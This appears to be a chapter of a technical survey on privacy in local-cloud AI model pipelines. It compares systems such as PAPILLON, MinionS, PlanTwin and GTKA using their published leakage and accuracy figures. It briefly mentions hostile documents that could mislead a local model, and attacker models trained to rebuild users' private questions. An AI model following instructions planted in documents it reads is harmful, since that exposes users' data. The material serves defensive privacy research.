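In *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), Li, Yu and Hirschberg, who also co-wrote PAPILLON, tried to measure the risk from combinations of ordinary facts. They collected 166 requests in which users reveal something about themselves, often without giving a name. One user wanted website text for a piano shop serving Nashville. A model estimates *k*, the number of people who fit everything the rewritten prompt discloses, much like the earlier calculation for the left-handed baker. This measure is called *k-anonymity*.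 They convert *k* to a score of 100 × log₂(*k*) ÷ log₂(400 million), so a prompt that fits 1,000 people scores 35 and one that fits 100,000 scores 58.

They then tuned PAPILLON's instructions for quality and *k*-anonymity, but not for low leakage, and ran it on the same 237 test requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, quality rose from 74.7% to 82.8%, but leakage also rose, from 24.9% to 35.8%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, leakage nearly doubled to 66.5%. Only the two smallest Llama models leaked less after tuning. A different judge scored these runs, so the numbers are not strictly comparable with those from 2025. Still, they suggest that PAPILLON's low leakage depended on instructions tuned to reduce it, rather than on rewriting in general.

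The *k*-anonymity score barely changed, staying near 95 for most models. When the estimator finds nothing it can count, it assumes the prompt could have come from any of 400 million English speakers. A high score can therefore mean that a prompt is safe, or only that the estimator found nothing to count.

### Sending only what the task needs

Researchers in 2026 have largely moved from removing identifiers to asking whether each detail is necessary. The idea comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for the situation, not on the type of information alone. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what condition it may pass. When a user delegates a task to a cloud model, the condition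 is that the task needs the information.

Huang, Cao and Yang apply this theory to rewriting in *Need to Know*. In one of their examples, a user mentions a peanut allergy. The cloud model needs to know this if the user wants snacks for a hike, but not if the user wants a program that renames files. A filter that removes health information would delete the allergy from the snack request, and one that removes only names would leave it in the request for a program. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) had already used a similar principle to search for the least a prompt needs to reveal. The search starts from the least revealing version of the prompt and adds detail until the answer is useful.

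Huang, Cao and Yang instead trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to make the decision in one step. They built a benchmark of 3,167 requests, 950 of them medical, and labelled the details in each as either essential to the task or sensitive and unnecessary. During training, a rewritten request earned −1 if it revealed even one unnecessary detail. Otherwise it earned

(share of essential details kept)^α × length factor,

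where α is between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, a rewrite that kept two of four essential details would earn about 0.71, and one that kept all four would earn 1. The length factor is 1 up to a target length and then falls, reaching 0.37 at twice the target, so the model could not score well by padding its rewrites. Both parts of the reward were necessary. Without the penalty for unnecessary details, 49.7% of rewritten general requests leaked one, compared with 8.0% under the full reward. Without the reward for essential details, the share of these that survived in medical requests fell from 71.0% to 29.9%.

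The next table gives results with GPT-4o as the cloud model. In the systems that use a local model, Qwen-2.5-7B writes the final answers. Presidio is a Microsoft tool that detects personal details and replaces them with labels. "Leaks" is the share of requests that revealed at least one unnecessary sensitive detail. For general requests, quality is the share of answers at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the full request. The medical requests are exam questions with known answers.

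| System | General: leaks | General: quality | Medical: leaks | Medical: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the full request | Unprotected | 100% | Unprotected | 79.5% |
| Local model alone | Nothing sent | 89.9% | Nothing sent | 47.3% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| *Need to Know* | 8.0% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 62.0% |

The medical questions are a better test of delegation than PUPA's emails, because the local model cannot answer most of them alone. The trained rewriter raised accuracy by 14.7 points over the local model and leaked far less often than PAPILLON, but it was much less accurate than GPT-4o given the full question. Presidio leaked less than the trained rewriter on these questions and scored higher. On the general requests, however, Presidio let through an unnecessary detail nine times out of ten, while the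 trained rewriter did reasonably well on both sets.

These leak rates count only details that survive in the same or similar words. Huang, Cao and Yang also had GPT-4o-mini look for facts that a reader could infer and for combinations of clues that might identify someone. By this broader standard, 68.4% of their rewrites had at least one privacy problem, compared with 76.4% of PAPILLON's. Risky combinations of clues appeared in 39.6% of their rewrites. Sensitive details that the user had never given appeared in 6.6% of their rewrites and 9.2% of PAPILLON's. For example, one rewrite added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child who had suddenly turned pale.

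### Agents that remember earlier tasks

An AI agent that acts for a user over many tasks can leak more than the latest request. It may store the user's address, insurance number, calendar and records of earlier tasks, and add any of these to a request because they might help. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for a dentist for its user. The cloud model needs a rough location and the kind of treatment to find candidates. The agent can then choose among them on the user's device, using the exact address, insurance number and calendar.

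PrivScope checks each outgoing request in stages. Ordinary software first finds values that match the stored profile and keeps contact details, account numbers and payment data on the device. The local model then decides which of the remaining details the cloud model needs, with a stricter rule for anything left over from earlier tasks. PrivScope makes the needed details as vague as the task allows, for example by giving a neighbourhood instead of an address or "dental concern" instead of "tooth pain". Seeam and colleagues set the level of vagueness in advance by testing sample tasks. After the cloud model replies, the agent uses the withheld details to pick an option.

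PrivScope was tested on 100 medical-booking tasks, with Llama-3.2-3B as the local model. It was compared with Presidio and a simple form of privacy rewriting, in which the local model received general instructions to leave out unnecessary private details. A separate model acted as an attacker and tried to recover the original private values from each outgoing request. The last column shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the cloud model.

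| Protection | Tasks revealing a sensitive fact | Sensitive facts revealed | Attacker's accuracy | Tasks with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 87% |
| Simple rewriting | 97% | 63.2% | 39.6% | 86% |
| Presidio | 94% | 58.2% | 29.3% | 73% |
| PrivScope | 88% | 56.0% | 23.1% | 82% |

PrivScope's clearest success was with the stored profile. Unprotected requests revealed 17.7% of the profile's sensitive facts, and PrivScope's revealed none. This protection comes from software that looks up known values, so it does not depend on a small model's judgement. The separate stages also made the results more consistent. Across five local models, the attacker's accuracy ranged from 19.4% to 23.8% with PrivScope and from 43.4% to 65.2% with simple rewriting. A weak local model is safer when it answers narrow questions about one detail at a time than when it rewrites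 a whole request.

Even so, 88% of tasks still revealed at least one sensitive fact in its exact form or an equally specific paraphrase. Most of the leaked facts came from the user's own request. Vaguer requests also changed the search results. With GPT-4o-mini, PrivScope's requests found only 54.1% of the clinics and other options that the unprotected requests found, although the answers were usually still good enough to act on. The checks added about three seconds per request on a MacBook.

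### Keeping the purpose readable

*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to posts written for other people to read. Its method, IntentAnony, first identifies what the writer is trying to do, such as share information or express a feeling. For each personal trait, it then lists the clues that together reveal it. It keeps the clues that the writer's aim requires, sometimes in vaguer form, and rewrites or removes the others.

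On a set of Reddit-style posts, this reduced a model's accuracy at guessing the writers' traits from 65.0% to 35.3%. The protection varied widely by trait, with accuracy falling from 59.3% to 9.8% for location but rising slightly, from 73.6% to 74.5%, for income. On a second set of posts, an earlier anonymiser reduced overall accuracy to 33.4%, compared with 41.0% for IntentAnony, but damaged the text more. Shen and colleagues ran their main tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far too large for an ordinary laptop, so the results do not show that a typical local model could do the same.

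IntentAnony is designed to keep the writer's aim readable, because a post that hides its point is useless. Seeam and colleagues likewise do not count it as a leak when a search for a dentist reveals that someone needs dental care. A user who wants to hide the task itself needs a different method, such as the disguised requests that Wang and colleagues use.

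## MinionS and PlanTwin: the cloud model plans, the local model reads the data

A user who does not mind revealing the task can let the cloud model plan the work and keep only the documents local. This suits questions about long records, because a local model would struggle to condense those records into one safe request as PAPILLON does. The cloud model receives the question and decides which smaller questions to ask, and the local model looks up the answers. In the school-trip tree, the cloud model would have A's job of dividing the question and combining the answers. But the provider learns the purpose of the work from the first message.

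### Minion: a conversation about a document

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) tests two systems of this kind. Its goal is to save money, and it states that it does not address privacy. In January 2025, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million tokens it read, so one question about a 120,000-token set of patient records cost about 30 cents. If a local model reads the records and passes on only the useful parts, the question costs much less.

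The simpler system, Minion, is a chat between the two models. Both start with the user's question, but only the local model has the document. The cloud model sends requests for information and the local model replies, until the cloud model can answer the question or the chat reaches a set number of turns. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, Minion cut the cloud bill by an average factor of 30.4 across questions about financial reports, patient records and scientific papers. But accuracy fell from 72.4% to 63.0%, and on the scientific papers the pair did worse than the local model alone.

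Narayan and colleagues traced the errors to two weaknesses of small models. In separate tests, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 70% of one-part requests but only 15% of four-part requests. Its accuracy also fell from 59% to 46% as the text grew from 512 tokens to about 65,000. In a free conversation, the cloud model often sent complicated instructions about the whole document, the kind of request small models handle worst.

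### MinionS: many small jobs

The second system, MinionS, replaces the chat with a loop of three steps:

1. The cloud model reads the question and writes a short program. It has not seen the document, so the program contains general rules for cutting the text into chunks and pairing each chunk with a simple instruction. Each pair is a *job*, and fewer than fifteen lines of code can produce hundreds of them.
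2. The user's computer runs the program, and the local model does the jobs in parallel. For each one it either abstains or returns an answer, an explanation and a citation. Software discards the abstentions and sends the rest to the cloud model.
3. The cloud model combines the results. It then gives a final answer or writes another program, which can build on what the first one found.

The table compares the systems. Its last two columns cover only the patient records, and the token counts include the question and the system's own instructions.

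| System | Accuracy | Cloud cost per question | Patient records: accuracy | Patient records: tokens the cloud model read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the full document | 72.4% | 23.3 cents | 74.8% | 120,100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 44.4% | Nothing | 46.8% | None |
| Minion | 63.0% | 0.8 cents | 63.5% | 1,850 |
| MinionS | 70.9% | 4.2 cents | 74.0% | 18,960 |

Narayan and colleagues report that Minion achieves 87% of GPT-4o's accuracy, and that MinionS achieves 97.9% at a cost 5.7 times lower than GPT-4o's. The local model alone achieves 61%, so Minion closes about two thirds of the gap between the local model and GPT-4o, and MinionS closes about 95% of it. The costs exclude the user's hardware and electricity.

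Saving money helps privacy to some extent, because shorter messages cost less and tend to reveal less. However, a token that names a disease costs the same as any other, so cutting costs doesn't favour removing it over other tokens. The settings that improve accuracy also send more text. Cutting the document into chunks of five pages instead of 100 raised accuracy by 11.7 points, but the cloud model then read 2.4 times as many tokens. On the patient records, MinionS matched GPT-4o almost exactly by sending ten times as much text as Minion did.

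### A question about a patient's records

Suppose a doctor has 300 pages of records on a patient called Jonas Weber. The doctor wants to know whether his kidney function has fallen since he started taking lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder that can harm the kidneys. With MinionS, the exchange might look like this:

| Step | What crosses to the cloud |
|---|---|
| The doctor types the question | "Has Jonas Weber's kidney function fallen since he started lithium in 2021?" |
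| The cloud model writes a program that cuts the records into 60 chunks and asks of each: "Find any eGFR result (a measure of kidney function) and its date" | Nothing new |
| The local model reads the chunks and abstains on 57 of them | Nothing |
| The computer sends the other three results | 88 in May 2020, 71 in June 2022 and 58 in March 2024, each with an explanation and a citation. One citation reads: "eGFR 58 on admission after lithium overdose" |
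| The cloud model answers that kidney function has fallen by about a third | Nothing new, but the provider now has the conclusion as well |

Nearly all of the 300 pages stay on the doctor's computer. The provider still learns a good deal:

- The question gives the patient's name, his medicine and therefore his probable diagnosis, and what the doctor is worried about.
- The answers give three test results with their dates.
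- The citations give whatever stood next to those results. The cloud model did not ask about an overdose and did not need to know of one.
- Even an empty reply is informative, because it suggests that nobody has tested the patient's kidneys.

The doctor could remove the name before sending the question. Software could also strip out the citations, but Narayan and colleagues included citations and explanations so that the cloud model could check the local model's reasoning, and a misread number is harder to catch without them. The local model could also have sent another patient's results by looking in the wrong file, because each question in the patient-record tests came with the files of ten other patients.

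The small model therefore has a lot of control over what gets out, although its instructions are about being useful and don't cover secrecy. Perplexity's commercial version of the local-cloud split explicitly lets a small model decide what gets out.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) report in *Mind the Trust Gap* that most of the feedback on the cost savings was about whether users could chat privately with a cloud model. They responded with a prototype that runs the cloud model inside a sealed area of the provider's hardware, where the operator should not be able to read the messages. So three of MinionS's developers did not treat dividing the work between models as enough protection by itself. Their demonstration still required trust in Microsoft's Azure, which hosted it.

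The case for dividing easy questions has also weakened since then. Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026), in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, report that at least one local model could correctly answer 88.7% of ordinary single-message questions. Cloud models are still clearly better at programming and web-browsing tasks, which tend to need many exchanges.

### What the returned messages give away

Narayan and colleagues did not test what a provider could reconstruct from the answers it receives. The closest evidence comes from systems in which two models write one answer together, word by word. In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave the cloud model a question and kept a supporting passage on the user's device. The local model sent its probabilities for each next word in one version and only the chosen word in the other.

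They then asked the cloud model to reconstruct the passage. Its attempts contained 41.1% of the passage's words when it had all the probabilities and 39.2% when it had only the chosen words, so sending only the chosen words gave hardly any more protection. This measure counts single words, some of which a model could guess from the question, so it does not mean that 40% of the facts leaked.

Checking the final answer for secrets is not enough either. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) hid a six-digit code in a private document and tested a method in which the local model drafts the next few words and the cloud model accepts or rejects them. The code never appeared in an answer, but in five of 48 sessions the cloud model received all six digits in a draft it rejected.

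The safest planner would get no results back. Yuan and colleagues also tested this, on school-level mathematics problems with the numbers hidden. The cloud model wrote a program for each problem, and the user's device ran it on the real numbers without reporting the outcome. This gave the right answer 69% of the time, compared with 92% when the cloud model received the full problem. The larger of their two local models scored 67% alone and the smaller one 41%, so the cloud model's program greatly helped a device that could run only the smaller model, but barely helped one that could run the larger. Arithmetic also suits this method unusually well. If the doctor's next question depends on what the first search finds, the cloud model can't plan it without some report of the result.

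Error messages from failed programs can also contain private data. In the design studied by *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), the cloud model writes a program that calls the local model whenever a step involves interpreting the user's data. If the program fails, the cloud model receives information about the error. Only 12 of 2,917 error messages (0.4%) contained private messages, notes or file contents, but the system did worse than an agent run entirely in the cloud, partly because the cloud model gets so little information about each failure. One proposed remedy is to have the local model explain what went wrong. This would make repairs easier, but the explanation could itself contain private text.

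Each new result can also contain a name or number that nobody listed at the start, so the local side has to screen every turn. *PAAC* (2026) has a local model propose what to hide, and ordinary software makes the replacements from a list. Entries are never removed from that list, so anything hidden in the first message stays hidden even if a hostile document later misleads the local model.

### PlanTwin: a plan made from descriptions

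Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, designed a system in which the cloud model never receives a passage from the user's files. It plans over a set of short, standard descriptions. They write the process as

*X* → *Z* → *P* → *Y*,

where *X* is everything on the user's side, *Z* the description sent to the cloud, *P* the plan that comes back, and *Y* the cleaned result of carrying out the plan. Only the step from *Z* to *P* takes place in the cloud. The local layer makes *Z* from *X* in four stages:

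1. Extraction: the local layer identifies what kind of object each file is, what it is about and what someone could do with it.
2. Redaction: pattern-matching software removes names, addresses, passwords and similar details.
3. Generalisation: broad categories replace exact values, so a file's age becomes "today", "recent" or "stale".
4. Schema projection: the local layer puts what is left into a fixed form that has no field for free text, file names or quotations.

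Yu and colleagues tested the system mainly on software and office work, but it could handle the doctor's question in roughly this way:

| Step | What crosses to the cloud |
|---|---|
| The local layer describes the files | "artifact_4: document, medication history, high sensitivity" and "artifact_17: structured record, laboratory results, recent, contains dates and measurements" |
| The cloud model plans: find the start date in artifact_4, extract the results from artifact_17, compare those before and after the date | Nothing new |
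| A local *gatekeeper* checks each step and runs it on the real files | Nothing |
| The local layer cleans the results | "Comparison complete, three results found" |
| The doctor reads the three numbers on the local computer | Nothing |

This time the overdose and the test results stay local, but the doctor's request still has to reach the cloud model in some form. PlanTwin describes how to clean files and results, but not how to screen the request. If the request went out as typed, the provider would learn the patient's name and medicine before seeing any description. Even without the name, the plan reveals that someone is comparing laboratory results from before and after a treatment. PlanTwin therefore protects the contents of documents far better than it protects the intent of the task.

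The plan can use only operations on an approved list. Yu and colleagues aim for mid-sized operations, such as "check this module for security faults". If the only operation were "process the whole project", the local side would have to do most of the reasoning, and an operation as small as "read line 42" would let the cloud model recover a file one line at a time. For each step, the gatekeeper checks whether the operation is allowed for that kind of file and whether it would reveal too much, and it can ask a person to approve anything risky.

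The cloud model never reads the files, so hostile instructions in them are less likely to mislead it. CaMeL, a defence against manipulated documents, addresses this danger directly. A hostile file might still trick a local model into describing it wrongly, but by default PlanTwin describes files with fixed rules and needs no local language model. This removes the weakest model from the decision about what to send.

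### A budget for each file

Many harmless descriptions can add up to an identifying one. PlanTwin therefore gives every file a disclosure budget. Each field has a cost, and the gatekeeper refuses a request if the total for a file *o* would exceed its limit τ(*o*):

Δ₁(*o*) + Δ₂(*o*) + … + Δ_T(*o*) ≤ τ(*o*).

Here Δ_t(*o*) is the total weight of the fields that the cloud model receives for the first time in turn *t*. For the laboratory results, the kind of file has a weight of 0.5, its subject 2, two content tags 1 each, its age 0.5 and its sensitivity 1, for a total of 6. A link showing that the file relates to the medication history adds 3, because links between files are especially revealing. If the limit were 8, the gatekeeper would withhold the link, since it would bring the total to 9. Repeating a field that the cloud model already has adds nothing.

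Yu and colleagues prove that if *N* files could fit the description at the start, at least *N* × e^(−τ) still fit when the budget, τ, is used up. With 1,000 files and a budget of 3, that leaves about 50 candidates. The proof requires each field to use at least the natural logarithm of the number of values it can take among the user's files. The prototype doesn't meet this condition, because it deducts 0.5 for the kind of file, when even two kinds would require 0.69 and all six would require 1.79. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the default deductions, and the budget is best understood as a sensible rule of thumb.

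A separate test shows why some limit is necessary. An attacker with a list of 15 candidate files tried to work out which one a description referred to. Random guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the kind of file raised this to 33.5%, adding its subject raised it to 78.6%, and a full description raised it to 94.1%. With 30 candidates, the attacker could still identify the file from a full description at least 88% of the time. The attack requires knowing the candidates, which is realistic for a project based on public code. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the attack with the budgets switched on, so nobody knows how much the budgets reduce these figures.

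### How well the plans worked

Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin, with Kimi K2.5 as the cloud model, on 60 invented tasks from ten fields, including programming, document review and database work. Their plan score compares the operations in a plan with those the task needs. For example, a plan with four operations that includes all three necessary ones scores 0.86. The second column of the table gives the share of listed secrets, such as passwords and personal details, that did not reach the cloud model.

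| Method | Plan score | Secrets withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Full files sent to the cloud | 0.843 | 0% |
| Files sent after pattern-based redaction | 0.887 | 83.5% |
| PlanTwin | 0.808 | 100% |
| Hand-written keyword rules, no cloud model | 0.653 | 100% |
| Best of six local models | 0.567 | 100% |

PlanTwin lowered the plan score only slightly with Kimi K2.5 and two of the other three cloud models. With the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, the score fell from 0.832 to 0.689. Redaction scored well, but on programming tasks it let through 88% of the secrets because many were inside code.

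The perfect secrecy score is less impressive than it looks. PlanTwin withheld every secret even when Yu and colleagues switched off the redaction stage, because the standard form has nowhere to put a password. The score also counts only secrets that appear in the message, not anything the cloud model could infer, including the identities that the attacker guessed easily. The plan score is limited too, because it measures whether a plan contains the right operations but not whether the work produced the right result. Keyword rules scored higher on it than every local model, so many of the tasks probably needed little reasoning.

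When one set of budgets had to last for 58 tasks, files in all ten fields reached their limits. The average score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but the score on programming tasks fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because later tasks needed the same files again. Cutting the limits to a quarter of their size reduced the average score for single tasks to 0.513. A user who works on one project for months would have to accept worse plans or raise the limits.

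### SplitAgent's undefined percentages

*SplitAgent* (She, 2026) proposes a similar division for companies, in which a local agent cleans documents and a cloud agent reasons about the result. The cloud agent receives more text than in PlanTwin because the local agent changes the wording only where it finds sensitive details. In a contract, for example, it replaces the name ACME Corp with "COMPANY_A", a payment of $150,000 with "AMOUNT_LARGE" and a due date in March with "DATE_Q1". The rules depend on the task and preserve what it needs, such as a contract's clauses or a program's structure. The paper tests the system on synthetic contracts, code, financial documents and customer-service records.

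| System | Task accuracy | Privacy protection |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cloud | 92.5% | 0% |
| Everything local | 69.2% | 100% |
| The same cleaning rules for every task | 73.2% | 79.7% |
| SplitAgent | 83.8% | 90.1% |

The SplitAgent paper does not define its privacy or accuracy percentages. Its privacy scale runs from 0% when the cloud receives everything to 100% when it receives nothing, but the paper gives no formula for the values in between. The 90.1% could be the share of sensitive items removed or the share of attacks that failed. In a separate test, attacks on SplitAgent failed 89.0% of the time, a similar but different figure. The paper also doesn't explain what counts as an accurate answer, which could mean very different things for a contract review and a customer complaint. These figures can't be compared with PlanTwin's 100%, which measures something specific.

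Some of the other numbers are inconsistent. Adapting the rules to the task reportedly made the results 24.1% more useful than fixed rules did, but the paper's score of 0.912 for adapted rules is 49% higher than one fixed method's score (0.612) and 29% higher than another's (0.705).

A sample message to the cloud agent in the paper contains the cleaned text and an "abstraction map" with "entity mappings". In She's algorithm, the abstraction map is the table that matches each original name with its replacement. If the message includes that table, the provider can look up COMPANY_A and find ACME Corp.

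## GTKA: breaking a private question into harmless-looking ones

MinionS and PlanTwin keep the user's documents local but still tell the cloud model what the user wants. GTKA, short for game-theoretic trustworthy knowledge acquisition, tries to hide the question too. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Beyond Local vs. External* for people such as a biomedical researcher whose single question about an unusual compound could reveal a whole research programme. The local model sends nine general questions in place of the private one and works out the private answer from the replies.

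Splitting a private query into harmless-looking ones is an older idea than chat models. *Words Blending Boxes. Obfuscating Queries in Information Retrieval using Differential Privacy* (2024) describes search methods that split a query such as "throat cancer" into "neck" and "tumour", so that neither search names the disease. *ConfusionPrompt* (2024) splits prompts for language models and mixes in decoys. GTKA uses no decoys but adds an adversary, a second model that learns to reconstruct the private question while the first learns to hide it.

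### Training a generator against an attacker

GTKA has three parts, all on the user's side:

- The *generator* reads the private question and writes the sub-queries. Its instructions for biomedical questions forbid the names of genes, proteins, cell types, diseases and drugs. They also require that the combined answers let a local model infer the answer to the original question.
- The *attacker* reads only the sub-queries and tries to write out the original question.
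- The *integrator*, an ordinary local model, reads the original question, the sub-queries and the cloud model's replies, and writes the final answer.

The generator earns a reward for each group of sub-queries *S* that it writes for a question *q*:

*R*(*q*, *S*) = α × quality − β × leakage.

Quality is the similarity in meaning between the integrator's answer and a reference answer. Leakage is the similarity between the attacker's reconstruction and the real question. Yao and colleagues set α to 2/3 and β to 1/3, so quality counts twice as much as secrecy. Here are four groups with invented scores:

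| Group | Quality | Leakage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Group B scores best overall. Group C reveals far less, but with these weights, its privacy doesn't make up for its poorer answers.

Training runs for five rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The generator writes four groups of nine sub-queries for each practice question.
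2. The attacker trains on those groups, with the original questions as the correct answers.
3. The improved attacker scores the groups, and the generator learns to prefer the one with the highest reward over the one with the lowest.

Because the attacker improves first, a disguise that worked in one round may fail in the next.

During training, this procedure sends all four groups to the cloud model, including the revealing ones that the generator will learn to avoid. A company therefore could not train GTKA on its own secret questions without exposing them, and would have to use harmless ones instead. After training, the generator writes and sends a single group. The attacker does not check that group first, so if the sub-queries are revealing, they are sent anyway.

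### A question about cartilage cells

One of the test questions concerned the Wnt/β-catenin pathway in chondrocytes, the cells that maintain cartilage. When a Wnt protein reaches a cell, it stops the cell from destroying another protein, β-catenin. The β-catenin builds up, enters the nucleus and helps to switch genes on or off. Sent directly, the question would have named the pathway, the protein and the cell type. The published example shows three sub-queries that GTKA sent instead, shortened here:

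| Sub-query | From the cloud model's reply |
|---|---|
| How can a molecule that binds to a cell stop it from breaking down proteins? | The signal blocks a "destruction complex", for example when Wnt stabilises β-catenin |
| How do proteins that cannot bind DNA themselves still affect genes? | They attach to proteins already on the DNA and recruit helpers such as CBP/p300 |
| How does a stabilised protein get into the nucleus? | Transport proteins recognise a signal in its sequence and carry it in |

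The integrator, a small local model, combined the three replies into an answer that closely matched the reference. It added that the pathway affects the balance between building and breaking down cartilage, which was the part closest to the researcher's interest. None of the replies mentions cartilage, so the integrator apparently supplied this part itself.

The cloud model named Wnt and β-catenin in its first reply, although the sub-query had mentioned neither, because they are the obvious example of the mechanism it was asked about. Together, the three sub-queries describe a protein that a signal protects from destruction, that enters the nucleus, and that affects genes without binding DNA. A biologist would probably think of β-catenin too. Because the cell type stayed hidden, so did the medical purpose of the research.

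### The biomedical and legal tests

For the BioQA dataset, GPT-5 wrote three questions and answers about each of 5,000 biomedical articles. For LawQA, it wrote one question and answer about each of 15,000 US court decisions. After removing weak and duplicate items, Yao and colleagues had about 12,900 biomedical and 12,600 legal questions, and kept a fifth of each set for testing. The biomedical questions, such as how the proteins PD-1 and CTLA-4 suppress immune cells, average 14 words. The legal questions average 128 words and include the facts of a case, such as a trial delayed by the prosecutor's back injury.

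The attacker had an easier task in the test than in training. It only had to rank a list of passages by how well they fitted the sub-queries, not write out the question. The list contained the passage on which the question was based and some decoys.

The next table compares GTKA with two other ways to protect a question. *Term filtering* removes sensitive terms before sending the text and restores them in the answer. *Token replacement* swaps pieces of the text for others that should produce the same answer. Quality is the ROUGE-L score, which measures, out of 100, how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. The last three columns give the share of questions for which the attacker's first guess was right.

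| Test and models | Quality: local model alone | Quality: GTKA | Quality: cloud model directly | Attacker: term filtering | Attacker: token replacement | Attacker: GTKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioQA, Qwen2.5-3B with Qwen-Turbo | 12.6 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 21.5% | 19.3% | 18.4% |
| BioQA, Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o mini | 11.6 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 14.2% | 12.0% | 11.1% |
| LawQA, Qwen2.5-3B with Qwen-Turbo | 28.7 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 23.4% | 21.2% | 20.4% |
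| LawQA, Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o mini | 28.8 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 25.4% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

GTKA had the best quality and the lowest leakage of the protected methods in all four rows. On BioQA, it closed about 58% of the quality gap between the local and cloud models for both model pairs. The gain was smallest on legal questions with Llama-3.1-8B, where nine sub-queries raised the score by less than a point. The cloud model scored only about two points higher than the local one there, so there was little room for improvement.

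The privacy gains are small. On BioQA with the 3B model, the attacker identified about 474 of the 2,575 test questions under GTKA and 553 under term filtering. GTKA's lead over token replacement was less than one percentage point in every row. A lead that small could arise by chance on a test of this size, although GTKA was ahead all four times. Yao and colleagues did not compare GTKA with PAPILLON. One of their other comparison methods, from *Privacy-Preserving Language Model Inference with Instance Obfuscation* (2024), was designed to hide a model's decision rather than the user's question.

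ROUGE-L measures wording, so a correct answer in different words can score badly. For this reason, three experts also rated some of the biomedical answers from 0 to 5. They gave GTKA 4.65 for accuracy and 4.72 for usability without changes. A method that disguises the numerical form of a prompt got 4.17 and 3.96. The experts did not rate answers from the local model alone or from the cloud model used directly, so these scores don't show how much of the cloud model's help GTKA keeps.

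Yao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. This table gives the BioQA results with the 3B model. An attack counts as successful if the true passage was among the attacker's top three.

| Version | Quality | Attacker's top three |
|---|---|---|
| Full GTKA | 16.4 | 36.1% |
| Written instructions only, no preference training | 15.7 | 38.5% |
| Trained for quality only | 17.1 | 40.3% |
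| Trained for secrecy only | 14.5 | 33.2% |

GTKA's gains come mostly from the instructions, since training against the attacker lowered leakage by only 2.3 points. Even a generator trained only for secrecy left the true passage in the top three for a third of the questions.

### How many passages the attacker chose from

A first guess that is right 18.4% of the time is worse than chance if there are five passages to choose from, and far better than chance if there are a thousand. Yao and colleagues do not give the number of passages, but we can work out a minimum from their other scores. One of these is the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the position at which the attacker placed the true passage, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. It was 0.284 for GTKA on BioQA with the 3B model.

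The true passage came first for 18.4% of questions, second or third for 17.7%, and lower for 63.9%. The average would be lowest if every passage in the middle group came third and every passage in the last group came at the very bottom of a list of *N*. The real average cannot be below that minimum, so

0.184 + 0.177/3 + 0.639/*N* ≤ 0.284.

This gives *N* ≥ 15.6, so the list had at least 16 passages. The same calculation for a test in which the three experts played the attacker gives at least 18. In the automatic test, random guessing would have been right at most 6.3% of the time, and the attacker did about three times as well. If the list had 100 passages, the same success rate would be 18 times that of random guessing. The difficulty also depends on the decoys, because a passage about cartilage is harder to tell from another about cartilage than from one about vaccines.

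A more serious gap is that the results don't include an attack on the original questions for comparison. If the attacker could match an undisguised question to its passage 90% of the time, GTKA's 18.4% would be a large improvement. If it could do so only 25% of the time, because a 3B model is poor at this kind of matching, the sub-queries would have added very little protection.

### "Privacy by construction"

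GTKA's design guarantees only that the cloud model never receives the exact text of the original question. Yao and colleagues call this "privacy by construction", but PAPILLON, or any program that changed one word before sending, would provide the same guarantee. The provider may still be able to work out what the question asked. That has to be measured, and in the measurements the attacker did at least three times as well as chance.

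The attacker was also weak, since it used the same small model as the generator, with 3 or 8 billion parameters, while a curious provider could use its best model. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the attacker's strength can matter. It tested research agents that search both private company documents and the public web, while an observer model reads only the web searches and tries to recover facts from the documents. On the same 100 tasks, the most private agent leaked something in 7.3% of cases with StepFun-3.5-Flash as the observer, and in 14.3% with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7.

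Their training method resembles GTKA's, because it rewards an agent for doing the task and penalises it for searches that reveal private information, but it worked much better. On the full test, the share of tasks in which the agent leaked a private fact fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while the share it completed rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. The trained agent leaked less mostly because it left out names and figures. It named the company in 16.8% of its searches, compared with 42.9% before training. A web search usually works just as well without the company's name, but GTKA has to hide the subject of the question, and the cloud model can't explain a subject that isn't mentioned. Wang and colleagues get round this by changing the task.

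### Why the pieces are not secret shares

A sub-query fits some questions better than others, unlike one of Shamir's shares, which fits every possible secret equally well. Suppose an observer starts with 1,000 equally likely research questions, and each sub-query is compatible with one in ten of them. If the sub-queries are independent, the first leaves 100 candidates, the second leaves 10 and the third leaves one. If the user had instead split the question into three Shamir shares, with all three needed to rebuild it, an observer with two shares would still have 1,000 candidates.

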